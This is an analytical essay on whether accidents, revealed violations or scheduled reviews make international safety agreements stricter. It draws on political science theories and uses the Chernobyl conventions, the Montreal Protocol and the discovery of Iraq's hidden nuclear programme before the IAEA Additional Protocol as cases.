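# Shocks and Scheduled Review: What Makes International Safety Agreements Deeper

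## What it means for a safety agreement to deepen

International safety agreements are the treaties and less formal undertakings by which governments set rules for activities that can do harm across borders, such as nuclear power, weapons programmes, ozone-destroying chemicals and shipping. Governments make some of these rules because something went wrong. A reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986, and five months later governments adopted two conventions through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). According to the IAEA's *Nuclear safety conventions*, one sets up a system for notifying other states of an accident that could spread radioactive material across a border, and the other sets up a framework for helping after an accident. Governments make other rules on a schedule. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 controls chemicals that destroy the ozone layer,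 and its members tightened those controls at planned meetings in 1990, 1992, 1995, 1997 and 1999, according to the UN Environment Programme's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* and the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025).

For people who want rules on a newer danger, such as artificial intelligence, a practical question is whether governments have to wait for a disaster to strengthen an agreement or can schedule the strengthening in advance. Answering it requires a careful definition of "stronger", because an agreement can gain members and a near-perfect compliance record while requiring almost nothing of anyone.

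### Depth, breadth and compliance

In a definition widely used in political science, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, measure a treaty's depth by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. A treaty that caps a tariff at 50 percent is deep if the tariff would otherwise have been 100 percent, but has no depth if it would have been 40 percent anyway. Because nobody can observe what would have happened without the treaty, they suggest using the situation on the day of signing or a projection of the earlier trend, and they admit that these estimates are crude.

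A safety agreement deepens when a change increases its members' obligations. Governments can make the duties stricter, make a non-binding promise legally binding, or strengthen the checks on whether states comply.

Broadening means that more states join while the duties stay the same. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)* lists 136 parties to the first of the Chernobyl conventions, including Kyrgyzstan, for which it entered into force on 17 October 2025. Kyrgyzstan has no operating nuclear power plant, and its joining did not change the duties of the other 135 parties.

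Better compliance with an old duty is not deepening either, though it is easier to mistake for it. By the mid-1990s a group of scholars whom Downs and colleagues call the managerial school had found that states mostly keep their treaties, with hardly any enforcement. They concluded that lapses come from ambiguous texts, weak administrations and economic change more than from cheating, and that help and openness would fix them. Downs and colleagues answered with a story about a school board member who wants to show that cutting rehearsals does no harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where rehearsals are down 75 percent, and fifteen in a district that cut nothing, counts the wrong notes, and finds few in either. But she has not controlled for the difficulty of the music, and orchestras that rehearse less may play easier pieces. Similarly, states that dislike being caught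 breaking treaties may sign easier ones. Their real-world example is the Mediterranean Plan, an anti-pollution agreement whose members reached consensus by removing any meaningful restriction on dumping.

Compliance still matters. A treaty does some good when its members begin to obey it, even if it gets no deeper, and one could reasonably prefer that to a stricter treaty that everyone ignores. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a paper on the world trade regime, distinguishes *de jure* depth, which is what members have agreed to do, from *de facto* depth, which is what shows in their behaviour. Deepening, as used above, means *de jure* deepening, so evidence of it comes from treaty texts, and evidence of its effects has to come from elsewhere.

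Downs and colleagues also modelled why deep agreements are hard to sustain. In their invented example, two countries would each set a tariff of 100 percent without a treaty. The bigger the cut they agree on, the more each can gain by cheating, and that temptation grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. Each country keeps to the agreement only because the other would respond to cheating by suspending cooperation for a while. The threat of a two-period suspension is enough to sustain a cut of 5 percent. With the harshest punishment available, a permanent end to cooperation, the deepest cut they can sustain is 37.19 percent. The general result is that stricter duties need stronger enforcement. Since nobody can punish an undetected breach, this is a good reason to count checking as part of depth.

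Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, argued that admitting more states makes a treaty shallower only if every member must accept the same limit, a condition that the common belief in a trade-off leaves unstated. If eleven states with different levels of willingness to cut pollution choose a single limit by majority vote, the preference of the sixth most willing state wins. If only the five most willing states vote, the third state's preference wins, and that limit is considerably stricter. But if a treaty can set a different limit for each state, as the Montreal Protocol did, admitting a reluctant member no longer weakens the limits on the others.

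Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, tested the same belief on more than 200 global environmental treaties, splitting depth into several features. Treaties with more specific obligations had fewer ratifications, provisions for monitoring and enforcement made no significant difference, and provisions for assistance raised the number. These differences are a good reason not to reduce depth to a single score.

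### Four questions to ask before and after a change

One workable way to judge whether an agreement has deepened is to ask the same four questions about it before and after a change.

1. What must states do?
2. Is it legally binding?
3. Who checks?
4. Which of the states that matter are inside?

An agreement deepens when the answer to any of the first three questions becomes stricter. The fourth question covers broadening, and whether the deepening applies to anyone whose conduct matters.

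The first two questions need separating because legal force and strictness can vary independently. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) describes how "legal" an international arrangement is along three dimensions: obligation (whether the rule binds in law), precision (whether it defines the conduct unambiguously) and delegation (whether third parties have authority to apply the rules, interpret them or settle disputes). It deliberately leaves out strictness. A conference declaration with no legal force could have exactly the same content as a binding treaty. The third question is also separate. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water is binding and quite precise, yet its members gave almost no authority to anyone outside their own governments.

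Counting members is a misleading way to answer the fourth question. Gilligan notes that the Montreal Protocol came into force in 1989 with only 29 states and the European Community, but they accounted for 82 percent of the world's consumption of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main chemicals at issue. The most important members of the Early Notification Convention are the 31 that run nuclear power plants.

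The early ozone agreements show why the three questions need separate answers. The Vienna Convention of 1985 was binding but called only for cooperation on monitoring, research and exchange of data. Two years later the Montreal Protocol, also binding, added precise limits on some CFCs and on halons, which are used in fire-fighting. But delegation hardly changed, since Abbott and colleagues rate it low in both agreements. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, members did not set up a committee to examine possible breaches until 1992.

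### Shocks and scheduled reviews

A shock is a sudden event outside the treaty calendar that changes what governments believe about a risk. In an accident, such as Chernobyl, a harm that had seemed remote happens. A revealed violation is the discovery that a member has been secretly breaking the agreement, as inspectors found in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. It damages confidence in the agreement's checks more than it changes anyone's view of the hazard. A scientific discovery shows that a danger is larger than people thought, even if nobody has done anything new.

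The standard example of a discovery is the thinning of the ozone layer over Antarctica. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin dates the first scientific warnings to the early 1970s and the start of negotiations to 1981, four years before scientists published the Antarctic finding. The finding could therefore have sped up the negotiations, but it did not start them. UNEP (2018), in a handbook on the Vienna Convention, gives a simpler sequence, in which such findings "catalyzed the global community to take action" and governments then agreed the convention, followed by the protocol.

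An event has to count as a shock whether or not a treaty follows. If only accidents that led to treaties counted, the claim that shocks deepen agreements would be true by definition.

A scheduled review is a meeting or assessment that an agreement requires at fixed intervals, whether or not anything has gone wrong. It comes in several forms:

- At a review conference all the members meet every few years to go over the whole agreement. Parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, plan one every five years.
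- An expert assessment puts the evidence in front of them. Article 6 of the Montreal Protocol, printed in UNEP's *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, obliges the parties to assess their control measures from 1990 onwards, at least every four years.
- Under peer review, governments report on their own conduct and the others question them. The Convention on Nuclear Safety works this way.
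- A revision clause sets out when or how members may rewrite the text itself. Article 109 of the UN Charter is one.

Peer review can run for decades without changing a treaty's text, and an assessment produces only information unless members have a way to act on it. The Montreal Protocol has both assessments and a way for members to act on them.

Some cases are hard to classify as a shock or a scheduled review. In November 2025 two expert panels told the ozone meeting in Nairobi that the atmosphere holds more HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas, than reported and estimated emissions can explain. The gap was between 9.6 and 13.3 kilotonnes, and the panels could identify no new source. So far this is a scheduled review that found an unexplained gap. If a member turns out to be hiding emissions, the review will also have revealed a violation.

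### From a text to a binding rule

A treaty becomes law in steps. The first is adoption, which fixes the wording, though newspapers tend to report an adopted treaty as if it were already law. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*, the states taking part must generally consent to the text, but a conference called to write a treaty can adopt it by two thirds of those present and voting, unless the same majority chooses another rule. Many bodies choose consensus, which lets any single state block a text by objecting.

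Signature comes next. The IAEA's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* explains that when a treaty needs ratification, signing it shows that a state is willing to proceed and obliges it not to defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime, but does not bind it to the terms. Ratification is the formal act of consent to those terms, and the interval before it gives governments time to win approval at home and pass the necessary laws. The duties begin when the treaty enters into force, commonly once a fixed number of states have consented, and only for those states.

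Members normally have to go through all of this again to amend a treaty's text, and the amendment normally binds only the states that ratify it. If the treaty sets no amendment procedure, every party must consent. Governments can also add a protocol, a further treaty attached to the first, which each member may accept or decline. The Montreal Protocol has a shortcut, called an adjustment, for tightening controls on chemicals it already covers. Under the article reproduced in the International Environmental Agreements Database's *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*, an adjustment binds all parties and takes effect six months after they receive formal notice, unless they decide otherwise.

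The delay between an event and an agreement's adoption shows how fast governments could agree on a text. The delay between adoption and entry into force depends on how many ratifications the text requires and how quickly countries complete them. For the Early Notification Convention, the first delay was five months and the second was 31 days. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which codifies the rules on treaties themselves, took ten years and eight months to enter into force after its adoption. Anyone who dated it by its entry into force would therefore look for its causes around 1980 rather than before 1969.

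Changes agreed at the same meeting can take effect at different times. In Copenhagen in November 1992, the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed both adjustments and an amendment. The adjustments bound every party from 22 September 1993, according to UNEP's *Montreal Protocol Handbook*. The amendment could take effect no earlier than 1 January 1994, and only if 20 states had ratified it, according to the handbook text on the legal website zakonpravo.kz. Ratification can continue for years after an amendment takes effect. The Kigali Amendment of October 2016, the latest entry in UNEP's *Amendments*, came into force at the start of 2019, but by November 2025 only 169 of the treaty's 198 parties had ratified it.

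The adoption date is the date for judging whether a shock moved governments, but judging whether it changed anyone's duties requires the later dates and the names of the states that had ratified by then. By the reasoning of Downs and colleagues, a text that governments adopt and bring into force within months may have gone through quickly because it required little of them.

### The exact question

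When an agreement deepens after a shock, would its members have deepened it anyway, and if so, when? This question has four possible answers, and people often argue for one with evidence that supports another.

The shock may have been *necessary*, meaning that agreements do not deepen without one. People who say that governments will regulate AI only after a catastrophe are making this claim. A single clear case of an agreement deepening at a planned meeting, when no shock prompted it, refutes the claim as a universal rule. But nearly every treaty has some alarming event in its past, so the claim can be tested only if we decide in advance how recent and how closely related an event must be to count.

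The shock may have been *sufficient*, meaning that deepening reliably follows such a shock. Cases where agreements deepened cannot establish this, however many there are. Testing it requires a list of shocks chosen without regard to their results, including accidents and exposed violations after which governments did nothing. A few such cases would refute the strict claim that deepening always follows.

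If the shock was an *accelerator*, governments would have acted anyway, but it led them to act sooner. Evidence for this includes drafts, negotiating mandates and scheduled dates that existed before the event. Showing it also requires an estimate of how long the work would have taken without the shock, which is always partly a guess.

The shock may also have been irrelevant. Accidents and treaty meetings both happen fairly often, so some accidents will precede meetings by chance. Ruling this out requires comparing, across many agreements, how often they deepen in the years after a shock with how often they deepen in ordinary years. The comparison is likely to show at most a difference in odds, since few regularities in politics hold without exception. The same tests apply to scheduled reviews, because a treaty that grows stricter at its five-yearly conference might have done so without one.

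## Why a shock or a schedule might move governments

When other states propose a stricter rule, a government can compare what the rule would cost it with the harm the rule would prevent. As a formula, it accepts when

$$p \times L \times s > c$$

Here $p$ is the government's estimate of the yearly chance of an accident, $L$ is the loss from an accident, $s$ is the share of the expected loss the rule would prevent, and $c$ is the rule's yearly cost to the government. Foreign ministries don't decide in quite this way, but the formula shows that a shock and a scheduled review can lead a government to the same decision by changing different terms.

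### The sum before and after an accident

As an invented example, suppose a government thinks serious accidents happen either once in 1,000 years, with probability 0.9, or once in 50 years, with probability 0.1. Its expected yearly risk is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.0029. An accident would do 100 units of damage and a safety rule would prevent half of it, so the rule is worth 0.0029 × 50 = 0.145 units a year. If the rule costs 0.5 units a year, the government refuses it.

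Then an accident happens, which in any given year is twenty times as likely at the higher rate as at the lower. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, raises the probability the government gives the higher rate to 0.002 ÷ 0.0029, or about 0.69. The expected risk rises to about 0.014 and the value of the rule to about 0.71. The government now accepts because its belief has changed, although the hazard and the rule have not.

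Now suppose that no accident happens and the rule is still worth 0.145. At a planned review, experts report that a new technology has cut the cost of the rule to 0.1, so the government again accepts it.

| Government | Weight on the higher rate | Yearly value of the rule | Yearly cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure, before an accident | 0.10 | 0.145 | 0.5 | Refuses |
| Unsure, after an accident | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.5 | Accepts |
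| Unsure, no accident, cheaper rule | 0.10 | 0.145 | 0.1 | Accepts |
| Already convinced, before an accident | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.2 | Refuses |
| Already convinced, after an accident | above 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.2 | Refuses |
| Firm sceptic, before an accident | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.5 | Refuses |
| Firm sceptic, after an accident | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.5 | Refuses |

If accidents work by changing beliefs, they should mostly move governments that were unsure about the higher rate. A government that was already nearly sure of it learns almost nothing from the accident, and it will refuse again because the burden that made it refuse before hasn't changed. A government that had all but ruled out the higher rate will barely change its view.

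The unsure government accepts some rules only after both an accident and a review. If a rule's cost is 0.9, the government rejects it after the accident alone, because the rule is then worth only 0.71 to it. If a review cuts the cost to 0.5 but there has been no accident, the government still rejects the rule, because it is worth only 0.145. The government accepts the rule after both, so it would be wrong to credit either one alone.

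A revealed violation may instead lead governments to raise their estimate of $s$, the share of the harm that better checks would prevent, while $p$ and $L$ stay unchanged.

The formula also omits the important problem of free-riding. A government can enjoy the safety that other states' restraint provides while staying outside the agreement or cheating on it. So a rule can satisfy the formula for every state and still fail because each would rather leave the restraint to the others.

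The formula also doesn't explain why people hurry after a disaster. Each quiet year should slightly lower the weight the government gives the higher rate, but in this example it would keep accepting the rule for about 47 quiet years. If only beliefs mattered, negotiators could take decades. Several theories of policymaking attribute the hurry to how briefly political attention lasts.

### Streams, windows and focusing events

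The best-known of these theories comes from Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, a book on American federal policymaking first published in 1984. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) summarises its three "streams", which run independently through the political system. In the problem stream, people come to see a situation as something policymakers should fix, perhaps because of a major event or complaints about an existing programme. In the policy stream, analysts and experts develop proposals. The politics stream consists of elections and other changes in the political environment. A policy window is the short period in which a recognised problem, a ready solution and favourable politics coincide.

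Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain that attention often moves to another problem before anyone can work out a solution from scratch, so people may have to prepare one before policymakers care about the problem. This implies that an accident will deepen a safety agreement mainly where somebody has already drafted stricter rules. Most opportunities for policy change pass before anyone uses them, so the theory would also lead one to expect many accidents to bring no change in the rules.

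That makes the theory hard to refute, and even sympathetic scholars have complained that it is too loose. Cairney (2017), in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, argues that the theory is popular because its flexible concepts fit most contexts, that this is also its weakness, and that most scholars apply it superficially. In hindsight, almost any treaty can be described as a meeting of problem, solution and politics. A fairer test would record which drafts existed just before each shock, and only then look at what happened next. If governments adopted strong rules from scratch as often as they adopted ready ones, the theory would lose its most useful claim. Zahariadis, in *Agenda-setting and Multiple Streams*, raised another possible difficulty by asking whether policy can change when a window stays open continuously. If policy changes just as much then, people do not act because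 windows are short.

Some policy windows are predictable. Hudson's *Policy Windows* cites a 1998 study of Canadian federal politics by Michael Howlett titled *Predictable and Unpredictable Policy Windows*. A review conference is about as predictable as a window can be, since its date is set years ahead and officials can prepare drafts for it. But ministers may still arrive with no sense of a problem and no political reason to act.

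Thomas Birkland, another American political scientist, studied the events themselves, which he called focusing events. A class paper by Russell (2005), in *Disaster Politics and Agenda Setting*, reports that he defined them as sudden, relatively uncommon, harmful, and known to the public and policymakers at the same time. The last condition excludes some shocks. For example, an intelligence agency may know of a secret weapons programme for years before the public does, so officials have time to decide how much importance to give it.

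In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, Birkland (1998) found that most of the natural disasters and industrial accidents he examined changed which issues dominated the agenda in their field. They could also mobilise interest groups, some of which tried to widen the issue while others tried to contain it. So even after a terrible accident, it will take advocates to move governments, and they will usually face opponents.

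This helps to explain why disasters differ so much in their effects on policy. Birkland's *After Disaster* compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska in 1989 did highly visible damage, and public outrage ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil-spill cleanup legislation. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania had effects that were harder to see, and it happened in a field that was already highly polarised. Birkland found that it had less concrete results.

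The oil case is a strong example of an event ending a deadlock, but it is weaker evidence that the event was necessary for legislation. Congress had been arguing about it for fourteen years and might have passed something the next year without it. The theory would be weakened if, among fields with similar advocates and opponents, visible disasters led to change no more often than invisible ones. It would also have to account for differences between fields, since Kingdon found transport policy more sensitive to crises than health policy, according to a class paper by Mowl.

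### Long stability and sudden change

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones offered a broader theory, punctuated equilibrium, which covers quiet years as well as disasters. The version in *Essays on Policy Dynamics* (Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues, 2006) starts from the fact that governments, like people, cannot attend to everything at once. Governments leave most issues to small communities of specialists, who can work on thousands of subjects in parallel, while presidents and legislatures can deal with only one or a few at a time.

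The specialists mostly make small adjustments. Where one interest dominates, it can control a subject for years with the help of a simple, favourable public image, answering complaints with corrections that keep policy close to where it was. Civilian nuclear power in the United States had an image of economic progress and technical expertise until opponents linked it to danger and environmental damage. When an issue reaches national leaders, newcomers who usually want change get involved, attention attracts more attention, and policy can shift a long way quickly. Baumgartner and colleagues regard a place on the leaders' agenda as necessary for major change, but reform often still fails at the point of decision.

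Their example is American crime policy. In the late 1960s, as crime and urban disorder increased, press coverage of crime, public concern about it and congressional hearings on it rose together. Congress passed a major crime act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Then the three measures diverged again, and the issue returned to specialists. They say none of the three can be singled out as the primary cause.

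They also compare politics to a pile of sand. As grains fall steadily onto the pile, most slides are small and a few are huge, and a huge one need not follow an unusual grain. Similarly, a great blow can set off a major policy change, but so can minor events that add up over years. An accident just before a treaty may therefore be only the last of many causes. A very large outside event also need not have a large effect. Baumgartner and colleagues cite James True's 1995 finding that domestic politics had more influence on American defence spending than the dissolution of the Soviet Union.

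Applied to treaties, the theory implies that specialists will make small changes at routine reviews and that large changes will come when heads of government pay attention. It also suggests that the two routes could combine, because institutions that reformers create during a burst of attention can outlast it. A shock might therefore lead to a new schedule of reviews that keeps working after the public has lost interest.

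The theory predicts that budgets will have very many tiny yearly changes, few moderate ones and more large ones than a bell curve would contain, and American federal spending from 1947 to 2003 fits this pattern. The theory would be in doubt if the changes followed a bell curve, as they would if budgets adjusted smoothly, or if sudden changes were missing at some levels of the budget or in some periods. For safety agreements, the evidence against it would be a long series of moderate, regular tightenings, or a large tightening that specialists agreed at a planned meeting while leaders and newspapers were paying attention to other things.

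### Crises and existing agreements

All of these theories began with the politics of a single country. Oran Young applied the idea to international regimes, the rules and institutions by which states manage a shared problem. In *The politics of international regime formation* (1989), he asked why states succeed in building regimes for some problems and fail for others that look similar. He treated regime formation as bargaining over terms that all parties must accept, and one of his hypotheses was that outside shocks or crises help such bargaining succeed. It would count against this hypothesis if negotiations after a crisis finished no sooner and no more often than comparable negotiations without one.

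In a footnote, Young warned that a crisis may affect an existing regime differently from one that states are still creating. His example is the agreement on northern fur seals. In the 1980s the seal population fell sharply, and the United States refused to ratify a 1984 protocol that would have extended the regime's life. Many people attributed the refusal to the decline and to a belief among American animal rights advocates that the regime could not cope with it. An alarming event may therefore convince people that an agreement has failed and that they should abandon it rather than deepen it. Shocks are also not the only source of pressure. Young's 1982 article *Regime dynamics* lists internal contradictions and shifts in the underlying structure of power, alongside outside forces, as reasons why established regimes change.

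### The case for a modest beginning

If most opportunities for agreement are missed and deep agreements need strong enforcement, governments might do better to start with an easier agreement, with either shallow duties or few members, and improve it later.

In the tariff model of Downs and colleagues, a brief threat of retaliation is enough to sustain a small tariff cut. This supports starting with shallow obligations, since states can keep a modest treaty while they have little power to punish each other, and build up reporting and inspection in the meantime. Better checking might then support stricter obligations, because in the model a cheater profits until the others respond. Exposing cheating sooner makes it less profitable and allows a deeper agreement to last.

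The argument's weakness is that nothing in the model makes states take the second step. A shallow treaty may convince the public that governments have acted, and so may remove the pressure for a better one. The argument would be weaker if shallow agreements usually stayed shallow, or if states kept deep ones for long periods without strong enforcement.

In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom observed that many multilateral organisations start with far fewer members than their designers eventually hope for, and argued that this can be a rational strategy. The keenest states agree on demanding rules among themselves, then admit others as they become more willing. The newcomers join an agreement whose depth they did not help set.

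Gilligan doubted that the major economic institutions had grown in this way. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the post-war trade treaty, admitted India at independence, although he counts it among the most protectionist states in the world. Former colonies of existing members also joined easily. The International Monetary Fund opened in 1946 with 39 members. The designers of the post-war monetary system wanted as many states as possible and cared little whether each one supported stable exchange rates. These cases weaken the claim that the strategy explains how successful institutions grew, though they do not refute the strategy itself.

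Adding members may also make an agreement harder to deepen later. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* points out that even if size does not weaken an agreement at the start, a regime may lose some of its ability to promote cooperation as it gains members. Where every member can block a text, each newcomer is one more state to persuade. A small club would therefore be wise to agree on a procedure for tightening its rules before it opens membership to everyone.

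### What a review can change

A review can deepen an agreement by letting states act on what they have learned. When they first negotiate a rule, they do not know how it will change the behaviour of governments and companies, but a few years of experience will show them. If the rule proved less burdensome or more effective than they feared, the next one is easier to accept. *The Politics of Expertise* (Kennard, 2017) models negotiations over new members of the World Trade Organization, in which the parties gather information to reduce this kind of uncertainty. From the final agreement, outsiders can infer only part of what the negotiators learned, because the agreement also reflects the parties' preferences. Likewise, a review that recommends nothing may mean that the evidence was weak or that its sponsors did not want to act on it.

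Learning can happen without a crisis. Baumgartner and colleagues accept that opposing groups who deal with each other continually can revise some of their beliefs, and that this can produce substantial compromise and important changes in policy. This weakens any strict reading of their theory in which specialists can make only small changes. It also gives some reason to expect results from regular meetings of the same officials, provided that they discuss evidence rather than just read out prepared statements.

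A second possibility is that regular reports build trust. Scholars of the managerial school argued that openness deters cheating, because a state that expects to be caught has less to gain from it. Reports might therefore persuade a cautious government that the others are keeping their word, which makes a stricter promise less risky. If agreements without reporting deepened as often as those with it, this explanation would be much less convincing.

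Falling costs persuaded the invented government that accepted the stricter rule without an accident. Costs may fall because of technology unrelated to the treaty, or because the first modest limits give companies a reason to develop substitutes. In the second case, the shallow treaty contributes to its own deepening. If this explanation is right, costs should fall before governments accept the stricter rule. If governments usually tighten the rules first and cheaper methods come later, the explanation is wrong, unless they were acting on a forecast of lower costs.

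The date itself may also matter. When no meeting is due, a government that dislikes a proposal can postpone its answer without consequence. A conference forces officials to settle a position and makes a refusal visible. However, a deadline is weak if governments know that another conference will follow in five years and that the old rules will continue until then. It is stronger if something will lapse without an agreement. If deadlines work, agreements should cluster around them, but they could also cluster because negotiators saved for the conference what they would have settled anyway.

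Regular reviews might even make the first agreement easier to reach. A state that expects to be bound by an agreement for decades has good reason to hold out for better terms. If it can reopen the terms in a few years, a bad deal will do it less harm.

### The most reluctant state

The arithmetic so far has covered one government, but when an agreement needs consensus, the state with the least to gain can block it. Suppose four states share the belief that makes the rule worth 0.71 a year after an accident, and the rule's burden on them is 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9. Three now want the rule and the fourth blocks it, so a shock can convince most states without leading to an agreement.

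Together, the three willing states gain about 1.0 a year from the rule, while the fourth loses only about 0.2, so they could offer it money or technical help in return for agreeing. They could also weaken the rule until the fourth state stops objecting. This would be quicker, and speed matters while the issue has people's attention, but the agreement would have little depth. The loss of depth is consistent with Baumgartner and colleagues' work on American institutions, where public priorities have less effect on policy when a proposal has to overcome more institutional obstacles.

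A shock can also raise the cost of agreeing. If an accident happened in one country, the others may present a new inspection rule as a remedy for that country's failings, and its leaders may find the rule humiliating to accept. If this raises the cost from 0.5 to 0.8, the government refuses a rule it would otherwise have accepted at 0.71. Rivalry can have the same effect. A government that learns how powerful a dangerous technology is may worry more about a competitor getting it first, and so see restraint as more costly.

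Recording which states change position after a shock would help distinguish between these possibilities. If states that were unsure of the danger change position, that would support the idea that governments learn. If states long convinced of the danger suddenly accept rules they used to refuse, something other than learning must have moved them, such as public pressure or a payment.

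## Iraq's hidden nuclear programme and the Additional Protocol

In July 1991 Iraq admitted to international inspectors that it had been secretly working to enrich uranium, although it had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1969 and accepted regular inspections. In May 1997 the IAEA approved a new model agreement, the Additional Protocol, that lets its inspectors see far more of a country's nuclear work. Few cases show stricter checks following a revealed violation so clearly, which makes this a good case for testing how much of the change the violation explains.

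### What inspectors could see before 1991

The NPT recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other members must accept safeguards, the accounting and inspections the IAEA uses to check that nobody has diverted nuclear material to weapons. Each country signs its own safeguards agreement with the IAEA, based on a model that the IAEA's Board of Governors, a council of member states, approved in 1971.

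*Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010) traces how this system worked and changed, largely from the records of Board meetings. It distinguishes the correctness of a country's declaration (whether everything it declared is still there) from its completeness (whether it declared everything). The 1971 model gave the IAEA the right and the duty to check both, but its detailed procedures were mostly for checking correctness. On routine visits, inspectors could go only to "strategic points" agreed in advance with the government, inside facilities it had declared. Governments did not have to report trade in nuclear equipment, or research or manufacturing that involved no nuclear material. They did not have to submit a new plant's design until 180 days before nuclear material entered it, so a government could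 lawfully build almost an entire plant without telling anyone.

The IAEA also had a stronger power. If its information was inadequate, it could request a special inspection at other locations, and the Board could refer a refusal to the UN Security Council. But officials came to see such requests as confrontational, and no special inspection took place before 1992. In *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, former weapons inspector Kelley (2023) considers that the IAEA has in effect forfeited the right by leaving it unused for about fifty years, with two minor exceptions, Romania in 1992 and North Korea in 1993. Romania is a weak exception because its new government asked for the inspection to clear up what the old one had done.

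Rosenthal and colleagues suggest that people may have tacitly assumed that national intelligence services would spot a secret programme and tell the IAEA where to look. That did not happen with Iraq, even in the year before the 1991 Gulf War, when several governments were tracking and intercepting its purchases for uranium centrifuges.

### What they found in Iraq

Before the war, IAEA inspectors went twice a year to the Tuwaitha nuclear research centre, south of Baghdad. Thorne (1992), who led one of the later inspections, writes in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* that the areas they visited covered little more than a quarter of the site. The press had speculated for years about secret work there, but nobody had given the IAEA hard information. Demetrius Perricos and Richard Hooper, also veterans of the Iraq inspections, recall in PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards* that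 inspectors had access to three or four places in a complex of hundreds of buildings. Iraq had surrounded the complex with a bank of earth at least 30 metres high after Israel bombed a reactor there in 1981.

On 3 April 1991, Security Council resolution 687 made full disclosure a condition of the ceasefire and gave the IAEA new power to inspect known or suspected nuclear sites throughout Iraq. A separate UN commission took on missiles and chemical and biological weapons. On 18 April Iraq declared that it had no material usable in nuclear weapons.

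The first team of inspectors arrived in May and found the bombed buildings at Tuwaitha stripped, and some wrecked further since the bombing. At Tarmiya, which Iraq described as a transformer factory, the inspectors noticed an electricity supply far too large for one. American experts who had worked on the wartime atomic bomb project studied the inspectors' photographs and helped identify the site as a plant for separating uranium isotopes with huge magnets. The next team tried to find the magnets. Guards refused to let it into a military camp, so two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by a rear exit. Two colleagues chased the convoy and photographed it.

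On 7 July Iraq declared three methods of enriching uranium. Thorne reports that it also revealed nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium, some of it imported, that it had never reported to the IAEA. Rosenthal and colleagues dispute part of this, saying Iraq had properly declared the ore concentrate it bought from Niger and Portugal. In September another team seized documents in Baghdad, including a progress report on weapon design. Iraqi officials held the team in a car park for several days but failed to get the documents back.

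Tuwaitha embarrassed the IAEA most. Its inspectors visited the site regularly, but Iraqi scientists had worked in buildings the inspectors had never entered. There they had separated plutonium from secretly irradiated uranium, converted uranium into other chemical forms, and tested enrichment equipment. Hooper says every element of the weapons programme began at Tuwaitha. The bigger plants were elsewhere in the country.

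Some of what Iraq hid did not break the rules. It had no firm duty to declare three large unfinished plants, because they had not yet received nuclear material. It also produced more than 100 tonnes of uranium concentrate at Al Qaim, in western Iraq, but safeguards procedures did not require it to report material at such an early stage of processing. Full compliance with the 1971 model would therefore have exposed the enrichment work but not the unfinished plants. This is good reason to think the IAEA needed new rules as well as more determined use of the old ones.

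The discovery also depended on Iraq invading Kuwait and losing a war. At least one government had already suspected Tarmiya before then. Rosenthal and colleagues doubt that the IAEA could have followed up such a tip a year earlier, because it would have needed much stronger evidence to justify a special inspection. Weak checks therefore make it less likely that anyone will discover the violation that would show how weak they are.

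### What changed quickly

Hans Blix, the IAEA's Director General, called for stronger inspections as soon as the violations came to light. He sent the Board the first proposals in November 1991. These required only the IAEA's existing authority, and the Board acted on them in February 1992, less than eight months after Iraq's July declaration.

The Board reaffirmed the right to special inspections but added that they "should only occur on rare occasions". Blix's paper had also said that he would use information from national intelligence services. The Board's text left this out, and Germany and Belgium complained. The Board also called on governments to report a new plant as soon as they decided to build it, and to supply a completed design questionnaire at least 180 days before construction began. The old deadline had been 180 days before nuclear material arrived, so the change closed a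 gap that could last for years.

A third set of proposals, on trade in nuclear goods, fared worse. In January 1992 the IAEA's staff suggested that governments report their exports, imports and production of nuclear material and equipment, and that inspectors check whether imported equipment had reached its declared destination. Canada worried about the cost of checking. Japan said it would have to make significant changes to its laws. Mexico objected to using a list of goods written by a small group of supplier countries. The reporting scheme that the Board approved early in 1993 was voluntary and included no routine checks. It covered exports and imports of nuclear material, but only exports of equipment.

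The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates national export controls, went further in 1992 by agreeing to control dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses. Developing countries in the IAEA disliked the group because they had no part in it, but it could agree without them. This fits the argument by Downs and colleagues that a small, keen group can set demanding rules first.

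### Two more cases while the Board was deliberating

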